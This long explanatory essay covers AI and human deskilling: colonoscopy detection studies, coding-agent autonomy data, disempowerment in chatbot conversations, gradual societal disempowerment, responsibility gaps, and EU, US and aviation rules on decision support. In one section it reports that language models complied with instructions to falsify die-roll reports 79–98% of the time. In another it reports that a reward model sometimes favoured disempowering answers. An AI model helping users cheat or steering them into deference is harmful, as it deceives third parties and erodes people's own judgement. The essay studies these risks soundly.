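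Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation" in their published reply to the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that when a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may put their effort into exposing more of the bowel wall or judging which growths matter, and that this is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The distinction is reasonable, but the Polish data don't show that the doctors got better at anything else. Three of the Polish study's researchers, responding to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, said they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

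### Two studies that found no decline

A longer study found no such drop in detection without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a single centre for three years after it installed AI in half its examination rooms. They matched 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it. Doctors who started with high detection rates maintained or improved them, while those with low rates showed no significant change.

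An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI. It also wrongly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, when that study included only experienced ones.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away completely. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

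| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. The researchers had expected the improvement to last, but after adjustment for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well after losing access to the AI as they had before getting it (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34), with no clear gain or loss of skill. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, which makes this result less certain.

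For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is consistent with a true fall from about 28% to 23%, but not with one as steep as the Polish study's odds ratio of 0.69. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths.

Neither of these studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. A stronger design would give AI to a random half of a group of doctors and later test everyone without it. Doctors in the Polish and Japanese-registered studies also kept doing many examinations unaided, so they stayed in practice. None of the three studies followed beginners who learned with AI from the start, and the Norwegian trial required at least 100 previous colonoscopies. Bainbridge's worry about later generations is therefore untested in this field, and the evidence on experienced doctors is mixed.

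### How programmers hand over to an agent

Coding agents, which write and run software for a user, provide more direct measurements of handover. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code asks for approval before each action, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale. Users can instead turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent when they see a problem, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop.

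Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. Among people with 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among those with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent stopping.)

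Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to stepping in when it matters. The rise in interruptions per turn counts against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention, but a turn can contain any number of actions. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) found that each instruction led to about five actions in sessions with novices and 12 in sessions with experts. If new and long-standing users differed in the same way, interruptions would fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions, even though they rose per turn. Expertise isn't the same as experience with the tool, so this calculation only illustrates why it matters whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action.

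People also supervised complex tasks less than simple ones. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. One reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many.

Handing over more can be sensible when the tool has improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The trend among ordinary users is harder to interpret, because those who reach 750 sessions may have been keener to give the agent autonomy from the start, and some may just have been changing a default setting they disliked. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the tool, and they describe agents from late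 2025 and early 2026.

In about 400,000 sessions, users still made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, according to Anthropic. Novices' sessions had a verified success rate of 15%, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level or above. The relevant expertise was knowledge of the subject, such as accounting rules for an accounting script. In sessions that produced code, people outside the software professions had a verified success rate of 29%, close to the 34% for people in them.

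These people may still direct the agent well even if they lose the ability to write code or never learn it. The danger is greater if the agent also takes over the tasks through which an accountant learns accounting. Neither study tested what users could do without the agent, so they measured the handover of work to the agent but not loss of skill.

### When handing over becomes disempowering

Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Under this definition, deskilling disempowers people only if they needed the lost skill to see the world accurately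 or to judge and act by their own values.

The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used software to look for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The most common severe risk, that a user's beliefs would become distorted, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send the AI's messages word for word. A few later expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

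The word "potential" matters because the researchers could usually see only the conversation, not what the person did next. Most of the flagged cases may therefore have done no harm. But a single conversation also can't reveal a dependence that builds up over months.

Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. That trend comes only from conversations that users chose to rate, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the AI, the users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

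Users gave these conversations more approval than average. Developers use human feedback to train models, so if people reward an assistant for making their decisions, training could encourage it to make more of them, even though neither users nor developers intended that. The researchers also tested a model that scores answers for use in training. It sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering answer, although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. People may also simply like to defer on some matters, and Sharma and colleagues don't regard all deference as harmful.

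### Could a whole society lose control by small steps?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the idea of gradual handover to entire societies. It argues that step-by-step progress in AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human influence over the future. In this scenario, current trends and incentives are enough to cause the loss, without a sudden breakthrough or hostile AI.

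The argument is that economies, cultures and governments have always needed people to run them, and this gives people influence. A government that depends on taxes from wages, for example, has a reason to keep workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI does most jobs better or more cheaply, competition pushes companies and states to use it, because those that refuse fall behind. Institutions then need people less and have less reason to serve them. As with the benefits office, each step can be reasonable for whoever takes it.

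Sharma and colleagues suggest an earlier stage, in which teams of people and AI compete with people working alone. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects their human members' values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still formally doing it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios in which humans gradually lose power assume that AI progress will continue uninterrupted in the meantime. People who are losing jobs or influence may notice and resist while they still have votes, money and the ability to strike, and a slow process gives them more time to do so than a sudden takeover would. But a slow process may never produce a moment alarming enough to unite people, and each country may fear falling behind if it slows down alone.

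Another objection is that people can control things without doing the work. Shareholders own companies they couldn't run, and patients choose operations they couldn't perform. Citizens might likewise direct AI systems that do nearly everything. This works as long as citizens can tell when the systems are serving them badly and can replace those systems. In year 5, the office still owned its software and had the legal right to switch it off, but without the software it could decide only a tenth of its claims.

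Earlier machines took over most farm work without ending human influence over governments, but farm workers moved into other jobs that employers and states needed people to do. Much therefore depends on whether AI will leave enough such jobs or, if it doesn't, whether people can keep their influence through laws and ownership. Kulveit and colleagues don't consider this loss of influence inevitable, and they call for research, regulation and international coordination to prevent it.

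The societal argument is a projection, and the studies of pilots, doctors and AI users don't test it. Those studies measured how well people performed particular tasks, or what people delegated to one company's products. A drop in adenoma detection doesn't show whether a parliament could lose control of its civil service. Measurements of institutions would be more relevant. An agency could, for instance, switch its software off for one day each year and record how many cases its staff can still decide correctly. If that number kept falling while the staff remained formally in charge of decisions, the agency could see that they were losing actual control before anyone needed to take the decisions back.

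## Who is morally responsible for a machine-supported decision

An official who can no longer decide a claim without software may still have to sign the decision. If the decision wrongly accuses a family of fraud, the official is easy to blame because they signed it. Whether the official deserves the blame depends on what they could have known and done.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold someone morally responsible for an outcome only if the person had enough control over it and understood enough about what they were doing. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) describes a responsible person as someone who knows the particular facts surrounding an action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives.

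Decision support can strengthen or weaken both conditions. A monitor that warns an anaesthetist of falling blood pressure adds to their knowledge, and an early warning also adds to their control because more treatments are still possible. A screen that shows only a recommended dose may leave them knowing less about the patient than if they had worked out the dose themselves. If the pump then changes the dose unless they object within five seconds, they also have less control.

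Ignorance isn't always an excuse. An anaesthetist who never looked at a working monitor is responsible for not looking. Similarly, how much the officers who approved the strike in Minab are to blame depends partly on whether they had a fair chance to discover that the building was a school.

Several people can meet both conditions for the same harm, so one person's responsibility doesn't necessarily reduce another's. If a surgeon and an anaesthetist both ignore an alarm, each may be fully to blame.

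Responsibility covers more than blame. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a European Commission report that separates blame for a past harm from giving a public account of it and paying compensation. The report also lists the duty to prevent future harm and the willingness to take responsibility as kinds of responsibility. A hospital can therefore owe a patient an explanation and compensation even if nobody there deserves blame.

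### The responsibility gap

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave, and this gives the operator control over it. If someone burns down their house with a normal candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is responsible, such as when a technician steering a Mars rover from Earth loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay.

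Now suppose the rover steers itself and learns from experience which kinds of ground are easy to cross. If it drives into a hole, the technician didn't steer it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover's choice depended on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias concludes that neither had enough control to be fairly held responsible, and calls this a responsibility gap. He expects such gaps to widen because people won't want to give up learning machines.

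The argument relies heavily on machines that keep learning while in use. Many current AI systems don't change between updates, so developers can test the version people will use. But nobody writes the rules such a system learns in training, and tests can't cover every situation. Wood and Rebera (2026) add in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that even experts may be unable to examine a large model fully before a new version replaces it.

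A bigger problem for Matthias is that people can often predict how many errors a machine will make, even if they can't predict which ones. The manager of the benefits office, for example, can expect the software to wrongly flag about 60 families tomorrow, without knowing which families they will be. By using the software and leaving officials little time to check it, the manager knowingly exposes families to that risk.

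Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. But people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing exactly what will happen, as when someone drives too fast past a school without knowing which child might step into the road. Matthias accepts that manufacturers may similarly be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly warning buyers of its dangers.

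The gap is therefore narrower than Matthias suggests. It remains when a carefully tested and sensibly used system makes an error that nobody had good reason to expect.

### Commanders, deployers and designers

Most replies to Matthias, several of which Danaher describes, try to trace a machine's actions back to people. Sven Nyholm likens using a machine to supervising other people. A commander can be responsible for an attack without firing a shot, and on this view the same is true if a machine fires. Designers can be responsible for foreseeable defects, and the organisation that deploys the machine can be responsible for using it where it works badly.

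Ezio Di Nucci argues that people lose no responsibility when they delegate. Hospital managers who divide a budget between treatments are responsible for the result, and Di Nucci sees no reason why letting a machine divide it should release them.

Danaher replies that delegating can be blameless even if the result is bad. Two farmers who ask a fair arbitrator to divide disputed land may have made the best choice available, whatever the arbitrator decides. This seems right, within limits. The hospital's managers remain responsible for choosing, testing and monitoring the machine, but it would be harsh to blame them for a failure that no reasonable test would have revealed.

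Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that either we can trace the harm to a person, who is then responsible, or there is no suitable person to blame and we are wrong to demand one. Even if this settles the question of blame, a family harmed by the decision could still reasonably want an explanation, compensation and someone with a duty to prevent a repeat. *Responsibility gaps and technology* connects part of this disagreement to a long-running dispute, older than AI, about how much attitudes such as resentment should matter in a theory of responsibility.

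### Why the nearest operator gets the blame

Even when designers and managers are responsible, the public may blame the operator of an automated system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. The crumple zone protects the driver, whereas the operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing blame.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and a different reading misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times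 blamed it primarily on human error.

Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. A pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The stall warning then stopped because the angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading. It started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports still concentrated on the pilots.

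The rules made this more likely. US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. Certification standards treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover fails, the only "malfunction" left is the pilot's.

Elish argues that operators deserve some blame but receive more than their share. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse and that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover. In another of Elish's examples, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018 while its safety driver may have been watching a television programme. But the car's software had also misidentified the pedestrian, and the safety features Volvo had built into the car, including automatic braking, were off.

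Elish chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often operators are unfairly blamed. In a counterexample from the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had found the manufacturer at fault before the accidents became public. This suggests that operators are most at risk of unfair blame soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has examined the design.

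### Feeling responsible for a drone crash

Operators can also misjudge their own responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone that repeatedly ran into problems, such as bad weather. The screen listed six actions, and a simulated AI greyed out any it classified as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could select any of the six, or only four, two or one. They had up to seven seconds each time to choose an action or reject them all.

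In the first nine videos, the correct action was always available. In the last one, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would experience at least one. They then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

| Selectable actions | Felt responsibility | Accuracy in the first nine videos |
|---|---|---|
| One | Lower than in every other group | Higher than in every other group |
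| Two, four or six | No significant difference between these groups | No significant difference between these groups |

People with one option also decided faster, and they felt that they had contributed less to the crash and knew less about it. It is unclear whether they blamed the AI instead. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility didn't change, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

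The last crash shows why feeling responsible is different from being responsible. Nobody in any group could have prevented it, yet people with several options felt more responsible for it than people with one. Having a choice between actions may have been enough to produce this feeling.

Another possible explanation is that some participants were thinking of earlier crashes that really were their fault, since the statement about "the crash" didn't specify which one. In the first nine videos, people with several options could choose the wrong one, while people with one option could go wrong only by not selecting it.

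Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But removing options improved decisions only when it left no choice. The researchers also warn about pseudo-choices, which look like alternatives but can't prevent the harm. By adding a useless second button, a company could lead operators to sincerely accept blame they don't deserve. The participants faced no real consequences and probably had little experience with drones, so professional operators might react differently.

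### Moral distance and delegated dishonesty

People can also feel less responsible than they are. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that interfaces can act as a "moral buffer" between people and the harm they do. The person affected may be far away and appear only as a symbol on a screen. The operator may also start to treat the computer as the decision-maker.

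One of Cummings's examples is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only to advise doctors. But if its advice usually proved right, an overworked doctor might start to follow it by default, and feel that the computer had decided to turn off life support. Another is a military planning tool that used a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature. Cummings thought the dog might make planning an attack feel too much like a game.

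Cummings supports the claim about distance with Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an authority figure told participants to give another person what they believed were real electric shocks. When participants could see the other person, 70% refused, compared with 35% when the person was out of contact. No computer advised Milgram's participants, so the experiments show that distance matters but not that decision support has the same effect. The examples of APACHE and the cartoon dog are only suggestions about what might happen.

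*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested delegation to machines directly. In its game, people privately saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest person would earn 35 cents on average, while someone who always reported a six would earn 60. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

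| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

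To cheat with explicit rules, a person has to give the machine an instruction like "if the roll is two, report six". With the dial, they can get the machine to lie just by asking for profit. Köbis and colleagues think this makes cheating easier because people can avoid admitting, even to themselves, what they have asked for. The researchers hadn't expected honesty to fall so much with explicit rules, which suggests that delegation itself makes some people more willing to cheat. The interfaces also offered different choices, but the main results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

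Someone who turned the dial to profit could have chosen accuracy instead and had a good idea of what the machine would do. They therefore met both conditions of responsibility, even if they never told the machine to lie. The same reasoning applies to a manager who tells software to recover as much money as possible and avoids asking how.

A human subordinate might refuse such an order. In a third study, people wrote instructions in ordinary language and reported that they had asked for some cheating in about a quarter of them. There was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. But when told to cheat fully, three of the four language models complied 98% of the time and the fourth 79%. Human agents were much more likely to refuse, even though they earned more by complying.

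The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones. Explicitly forbidding false reports also made the models comply less often. Still, an organisation that replaces staff with machines may lose people who would have objected.

### Losing the skill of moral judgement

People also need practice to notice what is wrong with an order. In *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, Brian Patrick Green defines moral deskilling as losing skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. The idea comes from Vallor's *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014), which argues that people need moral skills to develop practical wisdom and a virtuous character. Her examples include automated weapons and social robots.

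Moral deskilling could weaken the knowledge condition in a way that better data wouldn't fix. Wood and Rebera point out that a targeting system might correctly identify an enemy fighter but miss a reason not to attack. An experienced soldier might notice that reason without being able to write a rule for it. A soldier who had only ever approved the system's targets might know the same facts and not see why they mattered.

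Vallor thinks technology could also help people develop moral skills. Software that took over routine work might give a nurse more time to talk with patients about difficult choices. The studies of pilots and doctors make moral deskilling plausible, but they measured navigation and the detection of growths, not moral judgement. If moral skills fade, later reviewers may be less to blame for missing a moral problem, and the organisation that stopped training them would be more to blame.

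### Gaps that may be welcome

Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps may be good. He has in mind tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80, will fail one of them either way. The doctor may feel guilty for years, and other people may blame them for a choice with no good option.

People cope with tragic choices by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by passing the choice to someone else, or by deciding and living with the consequences. Passing the choice on often just moves the distress to someone else. Social media companies, for example, pay moderators to look at traumatic material so that other people don't have to. Danaher assumes that present-day machines don't suffer like this, so delegating a tragic choice to one could spare everybody that distress.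 But this works only if people then accept that nobody is to blame for the outcome.

Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems that take the competing moral considerations into account. He also wants people to keep making enough moral decisions themselves to stay in practice. Some critics suggest using a lottery instead. Danaher agrees this is sometimes best but thinks many choices, such as how to fund a group of hospitals, require someone or something to weigh the considerations.

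A more worrying objection is that organisations could use machines to hide their own part in a decision, which critics call agency laundering. A hospital that had cut too many beds could present every refusal to admit a patient as a tragic choice made by a neutral algorithm.

The case for welcoming a responsibility gap is therefore strongest when a hospital has openly debated its rule, had good reasons for it, and applied it correctly to a real conflict between patients. It may then be right to blame nobody because one patient did not get a bed. The hospital would still be responsible for choosing the rule and for any avoidable shortage of beds. If the patient lost the bed because their record contained the wrong age, that would be an ordinary error, and someone should answer for it.

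### Does a signature preserve responsibility?

Organisations often treat a human signature as proof that a person remains responsible. A signature has some value because it identifies someone who must explain the decision, and knowing this in advance can make people more careful. Cummings cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who had to justify their performance in a simulated flight made fewer errors of both omission and commission. However, these people could check the automation's output, and accountability can only encourage people to use control they already have.

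Patriot missile crews had the authority to stop a launch in automatic mode. Cummings says they had ten seconds to do so, while Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, put it at about 15 seconds. They say this was too little time to deal with false targets and establish by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. An operator who ignored an obvious warning might still deserve blame, but one who saw only a convincing false track would not deserve it just because they could have stopped the launch.

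Matthias considered having a human expert verify every diagnosis from a cancer-detection system and take responsibility for it. He rejected this because the system was meant for places without experts, and because he thought nobody would need the machine if an expert always had to accompany it. The second reason is overstated, since experts and machines can catch different mistakes. But an organisation that wants to save expert time will be tempted to have experts spend less time checking each diagnosis while still signing for it.

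Three questions help determine how responsible a person is for an error in a decision they signed. Could they have discovered the error with the time, information and skill they had? Could they have refused to sign? Would refusing have changed the outcome? If all three answers are yes, the signer is responsible even if they approved the case without looking. If any answer is no, they are much less responsible for the error, though they may still be to blame for claiming to have checked a case they hadn't.

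In the benefits office, an official with 90 seconds for a claim that needs 15 minutes would often fail the first question. The official might have a duty to tell the manager that the checks aren't real, but could lose their job for it. The manager and the ministry sign none of the decisions, but they have more control than the official over how many families the office wrongly accuses, because they could hire more staff or send fewer claims through the software.

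## How laws and regulators draw the line

Regulators can't investigate every signed claim to work out what the official could have known and done, so laws use simpler tests to separate software that supports a decision from software that makes one. The test may depend on how heavily people rely on the output, whether they can check it, what powers they have over the system, or what function it performs. These tests differ between laws, so the same software can count as support under one law and as the decision-maker under another.

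### When a credit score is a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

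An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for companies to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding an employee who approves whatever the software produces. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. When OQ asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept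 the individual factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The German court that referred the case saw a problem with this argument. If the lender alone had made a decision, OQ could not have got an explanation of the logic of an automated decision from either company, because SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the lender didn't have the details.

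The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract, according to the National Law Review. A 2023 analysis on the legal blog Verfassungsblog traces this conclusion to the German court's report that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* says the CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The German court still had to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

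The ruling therefore places the decision at the analysis stage, before anyone refuses the loan. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets it as covering banks whose staff take part but follow the score almost every time. If that interpretation is right, a company can't avoid Article 22 by having staff nominally approve decisions.

However, "almost all cases" measures only how often people agree with a score. Like an override rate, it can be the same at a bank whose officers check every applicant's income and debts and at one whose officers refuse everyone except the manager's friends. A court could tell the banks apart by asking what happened to applicants with low scores but otherwise good records. The phrase "draws strongly" also leaves unclear whether a bank that follows 70% of low scores falls within the rule.

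### Whether a doctor can check the reasoning

US medical law depends more on whether a professional can check the software. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that remains a device, and sets out its interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version dates from 29 January 2026. It replaced one issued on 6 January, which had replaced the 2022 guidance, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.

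Software escapes the definition only if it meets all four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a laboratory result or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

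To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language which data the software uses, how they built the algorithm and how well it did in tests. The software should also point out anything missing or unexpected in the patient's record. In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests what to do after a mammogram. It fails the criterion even though the doctor has plenty of time, because the doctor can't tell which parts of the record it used, which mattered most, or whether the results would apply to their own patients.

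The FDA also considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from their weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it still oversees a program that uses the same data to predict a heart problem within 24 hours. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, a time limit hurt people's own reasoning more than it increased their deference. This suggests a different mechanism, but gives the FDA just as much reason for concern about urgent decisions.

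Since the January revisions, the FDA has mainly treated urgency as a reason why a doctor can't check a recommendation, rather than as a sign that the software directs the doctor. The 6 January version still linked urgency to the third criterion in at least one place, which the National Law Review described as a possible oversight, and the 29 January version corrected the text. Several of the FDA's examples still cite both criteria.

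The FDA generally expects software outside its oversight to offer options, not a single answer. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. One example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and treatment history. This is sensible, because adding bad options to a list wouldn't give the doctor a real choice. However, a developer who wrongly believes there is only one good option may hide the others.

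The first criterion concerns the type of data the software analyses and has little to do with who decides. The propofol software in the operating theatre would be a device because it analyses continuous signals, whether or not the anaesthetist could check its reasoning. Software that analyses an X-ray is a device even if a radiologist has plenty of time to examine the same image, but software that lists follow-up options based on the radiologist's written report may not be. A test based on data type is easy to apply, which helps developers and inspectors.

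The fourth criterion is much closer to the difference between supporting a decision and making it, but it concerns what the developer intends the software to enable, not what doctors do. A hospital could buy software that explains its recommendations well and still give its doctors no time to read the explanations. Even when doctors do read them, they can be misled. In Chanda and colleagues' study, some physicians read the AI's sources and still accepted a wrong answer.

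### What the overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act starts with a system's purpose. It lists high-risk uses, including some in hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and the courts. Companies can sell and use these systems if they meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

Article 14 covers oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

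- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

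This requires more than a right to press "cancel", since someone who can't interpret the output can't oversee the system effectively. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors the overseer has to catch. An employer could train its recruiters, give them full authority to reject a score, and then send each one 900 applications a day. A regulator could argue that such oversight isn't effective, but would have to show it without a numerical standard in the law.

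These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, but the EU published an amendment on 24 July that delayed them, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU delayed them partly because the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

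Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement can't change what a system is for. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, applies this to employers, whose hiring tools may be high-risk even if a person makes the final choice. This removes one of the incentives that Green objected to, because a company can't avoid the high-risk category by hiring someone to approve everything.

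### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Some systems on the AI Act's list can still avoid the high-risk rules. Under Article 6(3), a system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and meets one of four conditions. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), which sets them out, says they should be interpreted narrowly. The system may:

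- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- perform a preparatory task.

A system that profiles people doesn't qualify for the exemption, even if it meets one of these conditions. Freshfields gives turning unstructured information into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task.

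Preparatory tasks are harder to define, because most decision support prepares a decision. Suppose software summarises a benefits application for an official. If the summary leaves out a payslip that proves the family qualifies, the official may refuse the claim even though the software made no recommendation. Under the draft guidelines, a preparatory function stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable from a high-risk system and doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence the case. A summary that officials read instead of the file would probably not meet that condition.

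The European Commission also tries to block two ways around the rules. If a company splits a hiring system into separate modules that extract qualifications, score them and rank the candidates, regulators should assess the modules together. The same applies to AI agents that work together for a high-risk purpose. A provider can't rely on terms of service that forbid high-risk uses if its advertising promotes them, according to the Commission's chapter on general principles.

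Providers still make the first assessment, under the supervision of national authorities. The Commission published the guidelines as a consultation draft in May 2026, and they aren't binding. Only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### Levels for aircraft and cars

Transport regulators often classify the function rather than how a person uses it. For example, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI into three levels, each with two parts, in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning.

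| EASA level | What the AI does | Authority of the person using it |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports gathering and analysing information | Full |
| 1B | Supports decision-making | Full |
| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions that the person directs | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the person's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with safeguards | Limited to stepping in when alerted |
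| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

The line between 1A and 1B closely matches the one between describing a situation and recommending an action. The scale also separates what the machine does from how much authority the person has.

A person's authority over a system can depend on rules outside the machine. The collision avoidance system TCAS doesn't use machine learning, but a learning system that gave the same commands would look like level 1B because it only advises. Pilots have to obey TCAS, though, so their authority to choose another manoeuvre is far from full. A certification engineer who looked only at the system's function would miss this.

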